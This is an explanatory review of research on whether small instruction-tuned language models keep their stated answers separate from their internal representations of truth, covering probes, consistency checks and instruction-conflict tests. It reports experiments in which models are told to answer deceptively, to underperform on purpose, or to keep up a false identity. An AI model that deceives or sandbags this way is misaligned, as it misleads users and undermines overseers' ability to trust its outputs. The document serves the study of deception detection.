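# Whether small instruction-tuned language models keep what they state separate from what they internally represent

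## Statements, internal representations, and what a boundary between them would be

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Developers turn language models into chatbots by training them to follow requests, and they will often follow even a request to give wrong answers. For example, a small model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris", but it answers "Lyon" when told to answer incorrectly. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, mark a large set of simple statements as true or false. It marked 97% correctly under a neutral prompt and 10% under a prompt that told it to be deceptive.

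When an instruction leads a model to output "Lyon" instead of "Paris", the model may still represent the right answer internally, with a later step replacing it. The instruction may instead have changed which answer the model represents as right, or the model may have barely represented "Paris" to begin with. The difference matters for detecting false statements from a model's internals, because this works only if the internal representation stays the same when the output changes.

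### Inside a model

A model's parameters are numbers that are set during training and fixed afterward. A small model here has up to about 10 billion of them. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) divide each layer's work into two steps. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network processes each token's numbers separately. The numbers at each layer and position while the model runs are its activations. Only the last layer's activations at the last token determine the next token, so any information that affects the choice must reach that position by then.

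In the Lyon case, the instruction typed into the chat changes no parameters, so whatever the model stored about France during training is still stored. The instruction can change the activations, which are what the model computes from its parameters on this one occasion. The question about "Paris" is therefore about the activations.

In pretraining, developers have the model predict the next token in a passage, then adjust its parameters slightly to make the actual token more probable. This produces a base model, which will continue any kind of text, including false text. All later training is called post-training. One part of it, instruction tuning, teaches the model to do what a request asks, and other parts push it towards answers that people rate highly. Herrmann and Levinstein remark that such methods make models better at telling users what they want to hear. None of these stages directly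 rewards a match between what a model outputs and what it has computed about the truth.

### The boundary and its three possible results

From here on, a statement is an answer or assertion in the model's output. An internal representation is information about a claim, such as whether it is true, that an investigator can read from the model's activations, usually with a probe (a simple classifier trained to do this).

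A model has a boundary for a given claim if its internal representation of the claim's truth stays the same when an instruction changes the statement, and if the model still uses that representation. The definition applies to individual claims because a model might have a boundary for capital cities and none for chemistry. It requires use because activations hold plenty of information that has no effect on the output, so a trace of "Paris" that no later part of the model uses would not count.

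A test of the Lyon case can come out in three ways:

- Separate: the activations still mark Paris as the capital, and a later step turns that into "Lyon".
- Merged: the inside moves with the statement. Whatever marked Paris as the right answer under the neutral prompt now marks Lyon.
- No stable representation: there was nothing steady inside to begin with. "Paris" came out the first time, but a differently worded question might have produced "Marseille", and the reading from the activations is just as changeable.

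On the screen all three look the same: "Paris", then "Lyon".

Many answers together provide a little more evidence than one. A model that scores 10% on true-or-false questions isn't guessing, because guessing would score about 50%. To be wrong that reliably, it must have worked out the right answers at some point, so it probably had a stable internal representation for those questions. But the score doesn't show whether the model kept the right answers internally or the instruction overwrote them. Some small models' scores are even less informative. Long and colleagues found that under the same deceptive prompt, the accuracy of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, fell from 96% to 49%. That is about chance, so a false statement from that model under that prompt is evidence of very little.

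A model can have the information needed for a true answer and still give a false one. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites a classifier that told truths from lies with 94% accuracy using only the activations at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, well before the output.

A model that contradicts its earlier answer may no longer hold that answer internally. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) gave Gemini, a much larger model from Google, standing instructions stating that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini adopted this identity, and they found it very hard to get it to stop. For comparison, they used prompts from MASK, a set of honesty tests that cast the model in roles such as a secret service agent hiding a security breach. With those prompts, telling the model that it could stop roleplaying and asking about itself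 almost always brought it back to calling itself Gemini. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen also did not have the same persistent effect as telling it that it was Qwen. Smith and colleagues conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen seems to have changed what the model believed about itself, which would make "I am Qwen" closer to an honest mistake than to a lie.

Their evidence is behavioural too, though, and a model that stayed in role well enough would produce the same transcript. They are aware of this difficulty. Suitably reworded follow-up questions often reveal what a model takes to be true, but such questions are least reliable when the model is keeping up a falsehood.

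Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a related result, that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback given in training is correct. They use the example of an AI weather reporter that receives readings of temperature, rainfall and wind, and must also answer questions about sunshine, which nobody has measured. Its developers can check its answers about rain against the readings but cannot check its answers about sunshine. One reporter might give its own best guess about the sun, while another gives whatever answer the developers would accept as true. If the two agree wherever the developers can check, feedback on their answers gives no reason to prefer the honest one.

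The theorem is about certainty, so it leaves room for methods that usually work. It also concerns training rather than testing, but a tester who sees only answers faces the same problem, because two models can give the same answer to every test question and reach those answers differently. Telling them apart requires evidence besides the answers.

### Whether to call it a belief

One could also describe this in terms of belief and ask whether the model still believes the answer is Paris while it answers "Lyon". Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet before anyone calls it belief-like, and a representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

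Accuracy requires that what an investigator reads from the activations be mostly true, at least on questions the model should be able to answer. Coherence requires that the readings be consistent with each other. If the model represents "Paris is in France" as true, it should represent "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence should not change the reading. Uniformity requires that the same method of reading work across subjects, such as cities, plants and numbers. Use requires that the model draw on the representation to determine its output. An investigator can test this by altering the representation and checking whether the answer changes. For example, if the investigator shifts the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, a model asked what to take out in the rain should recommend something other than an umbrella.

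No single condition is enough. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that scored over 80% on plain factual sentences but only 40% to 60% when the test included sentences containing "not". Those probes had detected something that merely coincided with truth in the training sentences. Coherence has a similar weakness, because representations of "most Westerners believe this" can be about as coherent as representations of "this is true".

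Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, later tested models against all four conditions. They found strong accuracy in large models, and altering activations along directions identified by their probes reliably changed behaviour. Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. These results give fairly good support for attributing beliefs to large models, but they are less informative about small ones.

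None of the four conditions requires a representation to stay the same under an instruction, so a boundary is a further condition. A representation could do well on all four under neutral prompts and still change to Lyon when the prompt asks for that answer. Herrmann and Levinstein raise the question of stability over time, including within a single conversation, but leave it open.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2025), in *Still no lie detector for language models*, treat whether language models have beliefs as an empirical question. They think it is misguided to object, as some people do, that a system trained only to predict the next token doesn't really know anything and so can't have beliefs. They argue that a system's training goal doesn't settle how the system achieves it. Natural selection favoured reproduction, but it still produced humans who can track the truth about some things. Tracking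 the truth could likewise be a good way to predict text.

Smith and colleagues raise a worry that is harder to answer. People work out what an animal believes from what it does, given a fair idea of what it wants. Nobody is sure what a chatbot wants, if anything, and all it does is produce text. A small change to the prompt can also shift its apparent beliefs, which has no real parallel in animals. Smith and colleagues still find belief a useful notion, but they count a system as having a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict its behaviour. On that view, a model could have a belief without any representation that a probe would find.

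In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) apply the predictive view. They asked models about 500 cases in each of three settings (kidney disease screening, a game of hidden roles, and forecasts of social science experiments), with 16 differently framed requests per case. Then they checked whether one number per case, standing for the model's degree of belief, could predict responses they had held back. For the most capable models it could, with predictions scoring between 0.8 and 0.95 on a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions were much worse for less capable models, so the word "belief" may fit small models least.

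"Represents" is a weaker term. It means that the activations contain information about a claim that an investigator can read, and it is the better word wherever it is sufficient.

Whether a model keeps its own statements apart from what it represents is also a separate question from whether it understands that other speakers can assert what they don't believe. Philosophers approach that understanding through Moore's paradox, the oddity of sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", whose two halves can both be true but can't sensibly be asserted together. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, gave such sentences to 12 models, the smallest with 3.7 billion parameters. The models mostly ranked them as people do, between a sensible sentence and a contradiction, and accepted them far more often when the speaker was only reading aloud from a worksheet.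 However, their written-out reasoning relied on a remembered rule about the paradox and never worked out what the speaker could assert from her evidence and beliefs. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, tested whether models can track a character's belief. Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, Carol sees only Anna paint it, and the model has to complete "Carol thinks the cup is". Three models of around 3 billion parameters failed to do this reliably and three of 7 billion succeeded. Inside models of 7 billion parameters and up, Steele and colleagues found one component that holds the colour and another that selects whether the question is about belief or reality. In one of these models, a probe at the colour word could tell perfectly whether the text gave the colour as a belief or as a fact, but the component there that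 controlled the answer did not make this distinction. The definition of a boundary includes use because information can be readable inside a model without affecting its answer. Passing or failing these two tests does not settle whether a model has a boundary for its own statements.

### Why small models

Small models can run on laptops and phones, where there may be no provider checking the output. Many also have openly published weights, or parameters, so an investigator can record and alter their activations. Outsiders can't do this with a model available only through an online service. Steele and colleagues made all their interventions on open models and could test the large commercial ones only by their answers. Long and colleagues chose their two main models, of 8 and 9 billion parameters, partly because other researchers had already built sparse autoencoders for them. These tools break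 activations down into parts that people can interpret more easily.

General findings about the internals of language models are often based on small models, because those are the ones people can inspect. Applying such a finding to a larger model is risky, even within one family. The deceptive prompt that lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama from 97% to 10% lowered the 70-billion-parameter Llama only from 98% to 60%.

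## Finding questions the model can answer and checking that its answers are consistent

A tester needs to know that a small model reliably names the right capital of France before telling it to name the wrong one. In the knowledge check, the tester finds this out by asking the model for the capital under a neutral prompt.

Checking consistency is more important for small models than for large ones. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked 26 models each multiple-choice question ten times with identical wording. At a setting that keeps randomness low, most models with 2 to 8 billion parameters gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on 50% to 80% of the questions, while three models with roughly 50 to 80 billion parameters did so on at least 96%.

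### Running the knowledge check

The variation comes from how software picks each token. The model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software adjusts these probabilities using a setting called temperature, then draws a token at random according to the result. A low temperature favours the most probable token more strongly, and at zero the software always picks it. Ten repeats at temperature zero should therefore give ten identical answers, even if the model gave "Paris" a probability of only 0.3, slightly more than the next most likely city. To see how firm the answer is, a tester has to sample at a temperature above zero or read the probabilities directly. Both are easy with open weights.

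A workable procedure looks like this:

1. Ask the question under a neutral prompt, with no role to play and no hint about which answer anyone wants.
2. Ask it in several wordings that have the same correct answer.
3. Sample each wording ten times at a temperature above zero.
4. Record the probability the model gives to each allowed answer, as well as the text it generates.
5. Keep the question only if the model gives the right answer at least nine times out of ten in every wording. Drop the rest and report how many went.

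The nine-out-of-ten threshold comes from Pinhanez and colleagues, who worked it out for questions with four or five options. If a model gives its favourite answer with probability *q* on each try, the probability that this answer comes up at least nine times in ten is

10*q*⁹(1 − *q*) + *q*¹⁰

The chance of passing is 99.6% for *q* = 0.99, 74% for *q* = 0.9 and still 38% for *q* = 0.8, so some fairly inconsistent answers pass. A model guessing among four options would give nine or more matching answers on only about one question in 8,500. True-or-false questions are riskier, because a guessing model would pass with the right answer on about one question in 93. Adding a second wording cuts that to about one in 8,700, provided the guesses in the two wordings are independent, which they won't be if the model tends to answer "true".

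Consistent answers can still be wrong, so the check needs an answer key. Pinhanez and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, at low temperature, was consistently right on 58% of the questions in a general-knowledge benchmark and consistently wrong on 22%. Mistral-7B-Instruct was consistently right on 23% of medical exam questions and consistently wrong on 54%. A consistently wrong answer may reflect a stable representation of something false, which might be worth studying separately, but the question doesn't belong among those the model can answer.

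Dropping questions would remove about two fifths of that general-knowledge benchmark for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at low temperature, and more than half at a temperature of 1. The remaining questions are easy for this model, so anything the later test shows about a boundary between what it states and what it internally represents applies only to those questions.

The probabilities in step 4 also need checking. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, interpreted them only where the allowed answers together held at least 0.3 of the total. Below that level, the model is more likely to output something else. One of their models tended to open with a blank line, and another wrote out a piece of arithmetic where a number should have been. They also measured how far a model's answer moved, on average, between four wordings of the same question, and treated two results as equal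 if they differed by no more than that. The same precaution is useful in a test for a boundary. If rewording alone shifts the probability of "Paris" by 0.1, a shift of 0.1 under an instruction is not evidence that the instruction had an effect.

### Changing the wording and counting the flips

Consistency tests go further than the knowledge check because they also measure how the model's answers vary. A tester can change a question's wording, or change its form by asking the model to produce an answer in one case and judge a given answer in the other. A tester can also compare an estimate the model states with what it does afterwards.

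Researchers have studied consistency across different wordings for longer than other kinds of consistency. In *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?*, Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024) measured how often a model's top answer stayed the same between paired sentences such as "X was born in Y" and "X is originally from Y". The original LLaMA-7B, a base model, scored 81.9%. Ten instruction-tuned versions scored between 80.5% and 84.8%, most of them higher than the base model. These models are now several generations old.

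Repeating a question word for word can't reveal this kind of sensitivity. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked four larger models to sort rules by whether a fixed check could settle them ("logs are retained for twenty-four months") or whether they needed judgement ("the disclosure is adequate"). The temperature was zero, so there was almost no randomness. When Rhodes reworded borderline rules without changing their meaning, Claude Opus changed its label on 33% of them and GPT-4o on 44%, compared with 5% and 7% on control cases.

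These percentages are flip rates, the share of questions on which the answer changes between two versions of a test. Flip rates are easy to understand but misleading for a model that favours one answer, because if it answers "yes" to nearly every question, its answer will rarely change.

Chance-corrected agreement, or kappa, allows for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of questions on which the two sets of answers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each set contains "yes" and "no". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table shows the calculation for two models that each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions twice, with the questions worded differently the second time.

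| | Says "yes" half the time | Says "yes" 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" both times | 425 | 905 |
| "No" both times | 425 | 5 |
| Changed answer | 150 | 90 |
| Flip rate | 15% | 9% |
| Observed agreement | 85% | 91% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.05 |

The second model's answers would agree at a rate of 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905, by chance alone, so the content of the questions explains almost none of its consistency. It answered "no" to 50 questions the first time and repeated that answer for only 5 of them. Random answers in the same proportions would have produced 2 or 3 repeats. The first model has a higher flip rate, but its answers depend far more on the questions.

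A low kappa also needs checking. Rhodes compared the four models and found kappas of 0.92 to 0.99 on clear cases but 0.20 to 0.50 on rules taken from regulations. Part of the drop came from the models having different thresholds. Out of 231 such rules, GPT-4o marked 41 as checkable and Llama-3.1-70B marked 145, including 39 of GPT-4o's 41. When two models' proportions differ this much, kappa can't get close to 1, even if one model's list contains all of the other's. It is safest to report the full counts with kappa, and to make half of the test statements true and half false so that a bias towards "yes" produces wrong answers.

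A small model that passes these checks, with the right answer in every wording and a kappa near 1, answers consistently under neutral prompts. The checks can't show whether it keeps what it represents separate from what it states, because none of the prompts so far require it to state anything false.

### Producing an answer and judging one

A model that answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France should also agree that Paris is the capital of France. If it doesn't, it may have had no stable representation of the answer. Work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, suggests another explanation.

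In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked Haiku to answer yes or no to whether a banana is yellow and whether it is red. Some attention heads (parallel units within the attention step) responded directly to whether "banana" and the colour fitted together, and others responded to a mismatch. The researchers found no clear evidence of the method they had expected, in which the model works out the colour of a banana and compares it with the colour in the question. When they weakened "yellow" and added "red" in the input to these heads, the answer changed from yes to no. The same heads helped to judge sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, again with no clear sign that the model had first done the addition.

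In *AI models don't have a unified "self"* (The Decoder, 2026), Josh Batson, one of the researchers behind these experiments, compares a model to a book that praises pizza on one page and pasta on another. He says it is a mistake to ask what the book really thinks, because "It's a book!" A model's contradictory answers may likewise come from different parts of it, with no mechanism to make them agree.

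If Batson is right, a model whose answers to the two forms of a question disagree may still have a stable mechanism for each form, one that produces "Paris" and another that rejects "Paris is the capital of France". A tester can check by repeating each form. If the model rarely changes its answer within a form but often disagrees between forms, separate mechanisms are a good explanation. If it also changes its answer within each form, its answers are probably just unsteady.

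The evidence for complete separation is weaker than the book comparison suggests. The Decoder describes the mechanism for knowing that bananas are yellow as unconnected to the one for confirming it, but Kamath and colleagues call their conclusion preliminary. They examined only a few prompts, and the heads that evaluate the statement still draw on the model's representation of "banana", so the two mechanisms may use much of the same information. Still, checking knowledge with open questions doesn't guarantee much about a later test that uses true-or-false statements, so it is better to run the check in the same form as the test.

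Models may also judge true and false statements differently. Kamath and colleagues needed a stronger intervention to turn "no" into "yes" through the attention heads for a match than to turn "yes" into "no" through the heads for a mismatch. They suggest that several checks may have to succeed before the model accepts a statement, while one strong sign of a mismatch is enough to reject it. This is a reason to count errors on true and false statements separately.

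### Comparing an estimate with later conduct

Li and colleagues tested whether language models state one probability and act as if they believed another, as people sometimes do when they bet. They gave nine open-weight models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, information about a coin of unknown bias. Some prompts showed a record of tosses, some gave only the number of heads and tails in such a record, and some reported a source's claim about the probability of heads. In six of the models, the researchers took two measurements. The estimate was the model's answer to how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses. The continuation was the probability the model gave to heads as the next item in the sequence, which is closer to conduct than the estimate is.

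An ideal reasoner would give the same number both times. If it starts with no view about the coin and sees *k* heads in *n* tosses, that number is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Li and colleagues used a slope to measure how much each reading changed with the proportion of heads in the prompt. A slope of 1 means that the reading rises by 50 percentage points when the proportion rises by 50 points, and a slope of 0 means that the reading doesn't move.

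In the three smallest models, which have 8 to 12 billion parameters, the estimate and the continuation responded to different information. A record of 64 tosses had little effect on the estimate (slopes of 0.02 to 0.32), while a reported probability had much more (slopes of at least 0.5). Llama-3.1-8B's continuation instead followed the record (slope of 0.74) and hardly responded to the reported probability (slope of 0.01). So when told that the coin nearly always lands heads, this model could repeat that in its estimate while its predictions of the tosses hardly changed. Qwen3-8B showed the same split, but less strongly.

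Part of the gap seems to come from having to turn a row of tosses into a number. After Qwen3-8B had counted the heads in writing, its estimates had a slope of 0.96 against the record. The wording of the question also mattered. When asked for the probability of heads on the next toss instead of the number of heads in the next hundred, the smallest models gave estimates with slopes of 0.43 to 0.66.

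In larger models, estimates agreed more closely with behavior. The estimate followed the record with a slope of 0.59 in Qwen3-32B and 0.97 in Qwen3.8-27B, although neither model could count the heads correctly more than 7% of the time. Qwen3.8-27B's continuation also depended on a reported probability. The evidence for this effect in larger models comes from Qwen3.8-27B alone, because the continuations of the other two models in that size range were hard to use.

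Size did not help with how firmly the models held an estimate. Suppose the record has 48 heads in 64 tosses, and then 16 new tosses come in with only 4 heads. The ideal estimate falls from 0.74 to 0.65. If the first record had been 6 heads in 8 tosses, the same new evidence would take the estimate from 0.70 down to 0.42. Li and colleagues used this to work out how many tosses an estimate was "worth" to a model:

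*w* = *m* × *a* / *S*

Here *m* is the number of new tosses, *a* is the slope of the updated answer on the old evidence, and *S* is its slope on the new evidence. For an ideal reasoner with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, *a* is 64/82 and *S* is 16/82, so *w* is 64. Across the nine models, *w* ranged from 20 to 53 when the 64 tosses were shown as a record and from 9 to 151 when they were summarised as counts. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. *w* was accurate only when models wrote out the counts and added them up before answering, ranging from 58 to 67 in the three models that Li and colleagues tested this way.

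Two prompts can therefore lead a model to the same answer now but to different answers after the next piece of evidence, so matching answers under neutral prompts don't guarantee matching behaviour once an instruction is added. However, the coin experiments concern information the model has just read, whereas a fact such as the capital of France is stored in its parameters, so the same gap may not appear there.

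Models' descriptions of themselves are an even weaker guide to how they behave. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave personality questionnaires to 12 instruction-tuned models, six of them with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and then had the models do tasks that measure related behaviour. One task was a card game that measures risk-taking. Another tested whether a model would change its answer to a moral dilemma after seeing a user's contrary opinion. In people, questionnaire scores predict such behaviour to some extent. In the models, only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the same direction as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Smaller Llama and Qwen models did no better than chance, and only Qwen3-235B was clearly above it, at 82%.

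Han and colleagues also prompted models to be agreeable. The models' agreeableness scores rose sharply, but the models gave in to users' opinions no more than before. Most links between the models' self-descriptions and their behavior weren't significant. The researchers used human patterns as the standard, but if the self-descriptions had predicted behavior in a different way than they do in humans, many links should have been significant in the opposite direction. Instruction tuning did make the questionnaire answers steadier on five of the six traits, so a model can describe itself consistently without the description having much to do with how it behaves.

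### Asking about an answer the model never wrote down

Testers may also want to check an answer that a model has supposedly chosen but not stated. In hangman, the host thinks of a word and the player guesses its letters. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) had four models act as host. After four turns, they copied the conversation and continued each copy differently. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted all the letters so far. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and no other. Under an ordinary chat set-up, the models passed in 2% to 12% of games. Some said no to every candidate, including the word they had revealed, while others said yes to several.

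These models had 20 to 235 billion parameters, but the explanation applies to small ones too. During a chat, only the activations change, and the model computes them from the text of the conversation. Software may save activations from earlier turns to avoid recomputing them, but the same text would produce them again. If the secret word isn't in the text, no record of a choice carries over to the next turn.

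Baldelli and colleagues prove this. Suppose the board reads "c a _" and the player guesses T. The host should fill in the letter if the secret is "cat" and refuse if it is "car". But the conversation is identical in both cases, so a model that works only from the conversation will respond with the same probabilities and can't be reliably right in both. Chat software normally discards a model's private written reasoning after each turn. When the researchers let the models keep it, the word was in the text but hidden from the player, and the pass rate rose to between 82% and 98%.

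The proof rules out keeping a freely chosen secret, but it still allows some kinds of consistency. A host that always picked "cat" would never contradict itself and would need no memory to do it. Stored facts work in much the same way. A model can compute "Paris" again from its parameters on every turn, so it makes sense to ask for the capital of France, give an instruction, and ask again later. But a researcher who tells a small model to think of a city without naming it, then asks for the name three turns later, can't assume the reply is the city it first had in mind.

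## Instructing the model to say something other than its usual answer

After a small model passes the knowledge check, a tester can instruct it to give different answers. An instruction-priority test pairs an instruction with a conflicting influence and records which one the model follows.

In one form of the test, a tester asks the model to contradict its usual answer, for example by naming a wrong capital of France. In the other, the model receives two conflicting instructions, such as a developer's system message, placed before the conversation, that requires plain prose and a user's request for JSON, a data format. The first form is closer to a test of whether the model keeps what it states separate from what it represents, because only that form asks for a wrong answer. The second shows how the model resolves conflicting instructions, and some researchers have looked for the outcome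 in the model's activations.

### Reading the score

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly under a neutral prompt. The tester then asks for a wrong option on each question, but still counts how many answers are right.

| What the model does | Right among the 80 | Right among the other 20 | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the instruction | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Picks options at random | 20 | 5 | 25 |
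| Avoids its usual answer every time | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Avoids its usual answer on three questions in four and ignores the instruction on the rest | 20 | 5 | 25 |

On the 20 questions where the model's usual answer was wrong, avoiding that answer leaves three options, one of which is right. Even a model that complies fully will therefore pick the right answer about a third of the time, or on about 7 questions.

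A score of 25 is ambiguous because a model could get it by picking at random or by following the instruction on only some questions. The tester can often tell these apart by asking every question several times with the options in a different order. A model that picks at random will get each question right about a quarter of the time, while one that ignores the instruction on particular questions will keep getting those right. A model that always picks the same letter will also score about 25 if the right answers are spread evenly over the letters. Shuffling reveals this too, because the model will keep picking that letter whichever option is there.

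None of these scores settles whether the model has a boundary. A model that scores 80 gave only its usual answers, so the tester couldn't see whether its internal representation would stay the same when its answers changed. It may have a boundary and decline to give wrong answers, or it may have failed to act on the instruction. A model that scores 7 followed the instruction perfectly, so it must have computed the right answers at some point. But its score, like Llama-3.1-8B's reliably wrong true-or-false answers, fits both the separate and the merged result.

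### Wrong options, opposite sentiments and doubled answers

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, ran tests like this on five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. They used three tasks with three datasets each. In the multiple-choice task, the conflicting instruction was to choose an incorrect option. In the sentiment task, where the model labels a text such as a film review as positive or negative, the instruction was to give the opposite label. In the arithmetic task, the instruction was to give twice the correct answer. They wrote three wordings of each instruction, ran the models at temperature zero, and switched off the written reasoning that these models can produce before answering.

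They scored every reply against the original correct answer, so a high score under the conflicting instruction means that the model ignored it. Their main measure is the instruction-following failure rate:

failure rate = (questions right under both instructions) / (questions right under the standard instruction)

Counting only the questions that the model got right under the standard instruction is a basic check that it knows the answers, though one answer at temperature zero is a much weaker check than repeated sampling. In the 100-question example, the failure rate is 100% for the model that ignores the instruction, 25% for the one that picks at random and 0% for the one that complies.

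The table gives results for one dataset per task, averaged over the three wordings. Each cell shows accuracy under the standard instruction, then the failure rate.

| Model | Wrong option (school science) | Opposite sentiment (film reviews) | Twice the answer (word problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 65%, 80% | 82%, 94% | 27%, 61% |
| 2B | 80%, 92% | 85%, 84% | 40%, 24% |
| 4B | 92%, 36% | 89%, 37% | 71%, 25% |
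| 9B | 95%, 20% | 90%, 50% | 81%, 4% |
| 27B | 98%, 1% | 92%, 9% | 94%, 6% |
| Failure rate from random answers | 25% | 50% | near 0% |

The two smallest models mostly still gave the correct option or the true sentiment. On a set of reading-comprehension questions, they failed to follow the instruction 96% and 98% of the time. The 27-billion-parameter model usually followed the instruction. Accuracy on the sentiment task hardly changed with model size, so better task performance can't explain why the larger models complied more often on that task.

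Some of the middle results are close to what random answers would produce. The 9-billion-parameter model had a failure rate of 25% on the reading questions, which is the rate for random choice among four options. Its 50% on film reviews matches random choice between two labels, but is an average over wordings that gave very different results. On a set of sentences from financial news, the same model's failure rate averaged 57% with a standard deviation of 47 points. With only three wordings, a spread that wide is possible only if the model nearly always followed the instruction in one wording and mostly failed to follow it in another. A test with a single wording could have produced either result.

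The scoring of the first two tasks also misses refusals and answers outside the allowed letters or labels. Farajidizaji and Raina counted the allowed option with the highest model score as the model's choice, even if the model would have written something else.

Because they tested only one family, they can't separate the effect of size from the effect of how Alibaba trains its models. Size is not the whole explanation, since some very large models failed questions in *Inverse IFEval* (2025) that call for deliberately incorrect answers. On the English questions of this type in the benchmark, which comes from ByteDance and three Chinese universities, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0%, while OpenAI's o3-mini scored 94%. The version of Qwen3-30B that reasons in writing before it answers scored 57%, compared with 14% for the version that doesn't.

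### Why doubling is the telling task

A model can choose a wrong option without working out the right one, since three of the four options are wrong. With two sentiment labels, guessing gives the opposite label half the time. A model is much less likely to double the answer to a word problem by accident. If the answer is 17, the model has to output 34, and almost any way of getting 34 involves working out 17 first. The prompt told the models to return only the final answer, so a model that complied had to compute 17 in its activations. An output of 34 is therefore good evidence that the model computed one answer and stated another.

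This test has two limits. The model might double the quantities at the start and never compute 17. Also, 34 is the correct answer to the question as the instruction redefined it, so the model isn't stating a falsehood. Success shows that a model can work out one value and output another, but not what happens to its representation of a fact when it has to deny that fact.

The task's main advantage is that a reply can be checked against exactly twice the original answer, but Farajidizaji and Raina checked only whether the reply matched the original. As a result, 34 and 16 both counted as avoiding the failure. This matters most for the smaller models. The 2-billion-parameter model failed 24% of the time on word problems, compared with 92% on wrong options. It may have doubled its answers, or the harder instruction may have led it to output unrelated numbers. Counting the exact doubles would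 show which happened.

The same model solved only about 11 of the 180 problems in a second arithmetic set under the standard instruction, so its 22% failure rate there represents two or three problems. The 27-billion-parameter model solved 97% of that set, more than the 9-billion model, but it was also more likely to repeat its original answer when told to give a different one, doing so on 18% of the problems it had solved.

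### Wrong answers that don't depend on the right one

Small models sometimes respond to a request for bad answers by falling back on a favourite letter. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, gave three small models exam questions with ten options each, 500 in each of four subjects. Chance is 10%, so a score well below that suggests that a model is using its knowledge of the right answers to avoid them. One prompt told the models to underperform deliberately, as if they were much weaker, but none scored below chance in any subject.

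Two of the models mostly ignored the prompt to underperform. On economics questions, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 54.6% when answering honestly and 54.8% when asked to underperform. When asked for the option least likely to be correct, it scored 2.4%. Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern and fell to 3.0%. Both models could find the right answer and avoid it, but only when the instruction spelled out what to do. A tester who tried only the first prompt would have concluded that they couldn't depart from their usual answers.

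Llama-3-8B changed its answers when told to underperform, and its economics score fell from 49% to 30%. Across the four subjects, it chose E or F for 58% of its answers, regardless of which option was correct. On physics questions whose right answer was E, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points, whereas it would have fallen if the model had been avoiding the right answer.

A more detailed instruction made this worse. In *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, Cacioli (2026) told two Llama models to identify the most likely answer and then avoid it. Llama-3-8B chose the letter I on 99.9% of the questions and Llama-3.1-8B on 87.4%. Both also chose I every time when the prompt specified the answer format but contained no question. Llama-3-8B's answers no longer depended on the questions, but a tester who saw only its accuracy fall from 38% to 10%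 could mistake this for partial compliance.

Llama-3.1-8B reversed true-or-false labels when Long and colleagues told it to be deceptive. It therefore seems able to swap two labels, but it may not be able to keep track of one option out of ten while choosing another. Cacioli tried only one two-step instruction and lists other possible causes, including the reduced numerical precision at which the models ran. For a boundary test on a small model, a one-step instruction with two possible answers is safer. Recording how often the model picks each letter, as well as its accuracy, also helps.

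### When two instructions conflict

Developers usually intend the system message to take priority over the user's. *IH-Benchmark* (2026), by McCauley, Kan and Martin of the security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations. On average, they followed the system message in 84.6% of the cases where it conflicted with the user's. GPT 5.4 did so in 98% and Qwen 3 235B in 60%.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, four of them small, on 41 pairs of incompatible requirements, such as writing in the past or the present tense. A program checked which requirement each reply met. When the prompt contained only one requirement, every model met it at least 94% of the time, so the models could meet either requirement. When the system message contained one requirement and the user's message contained its opposite, replies met the system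 message's requirement between 10% (Llama-3.1-8B) and 96% of the time, depending on the model.

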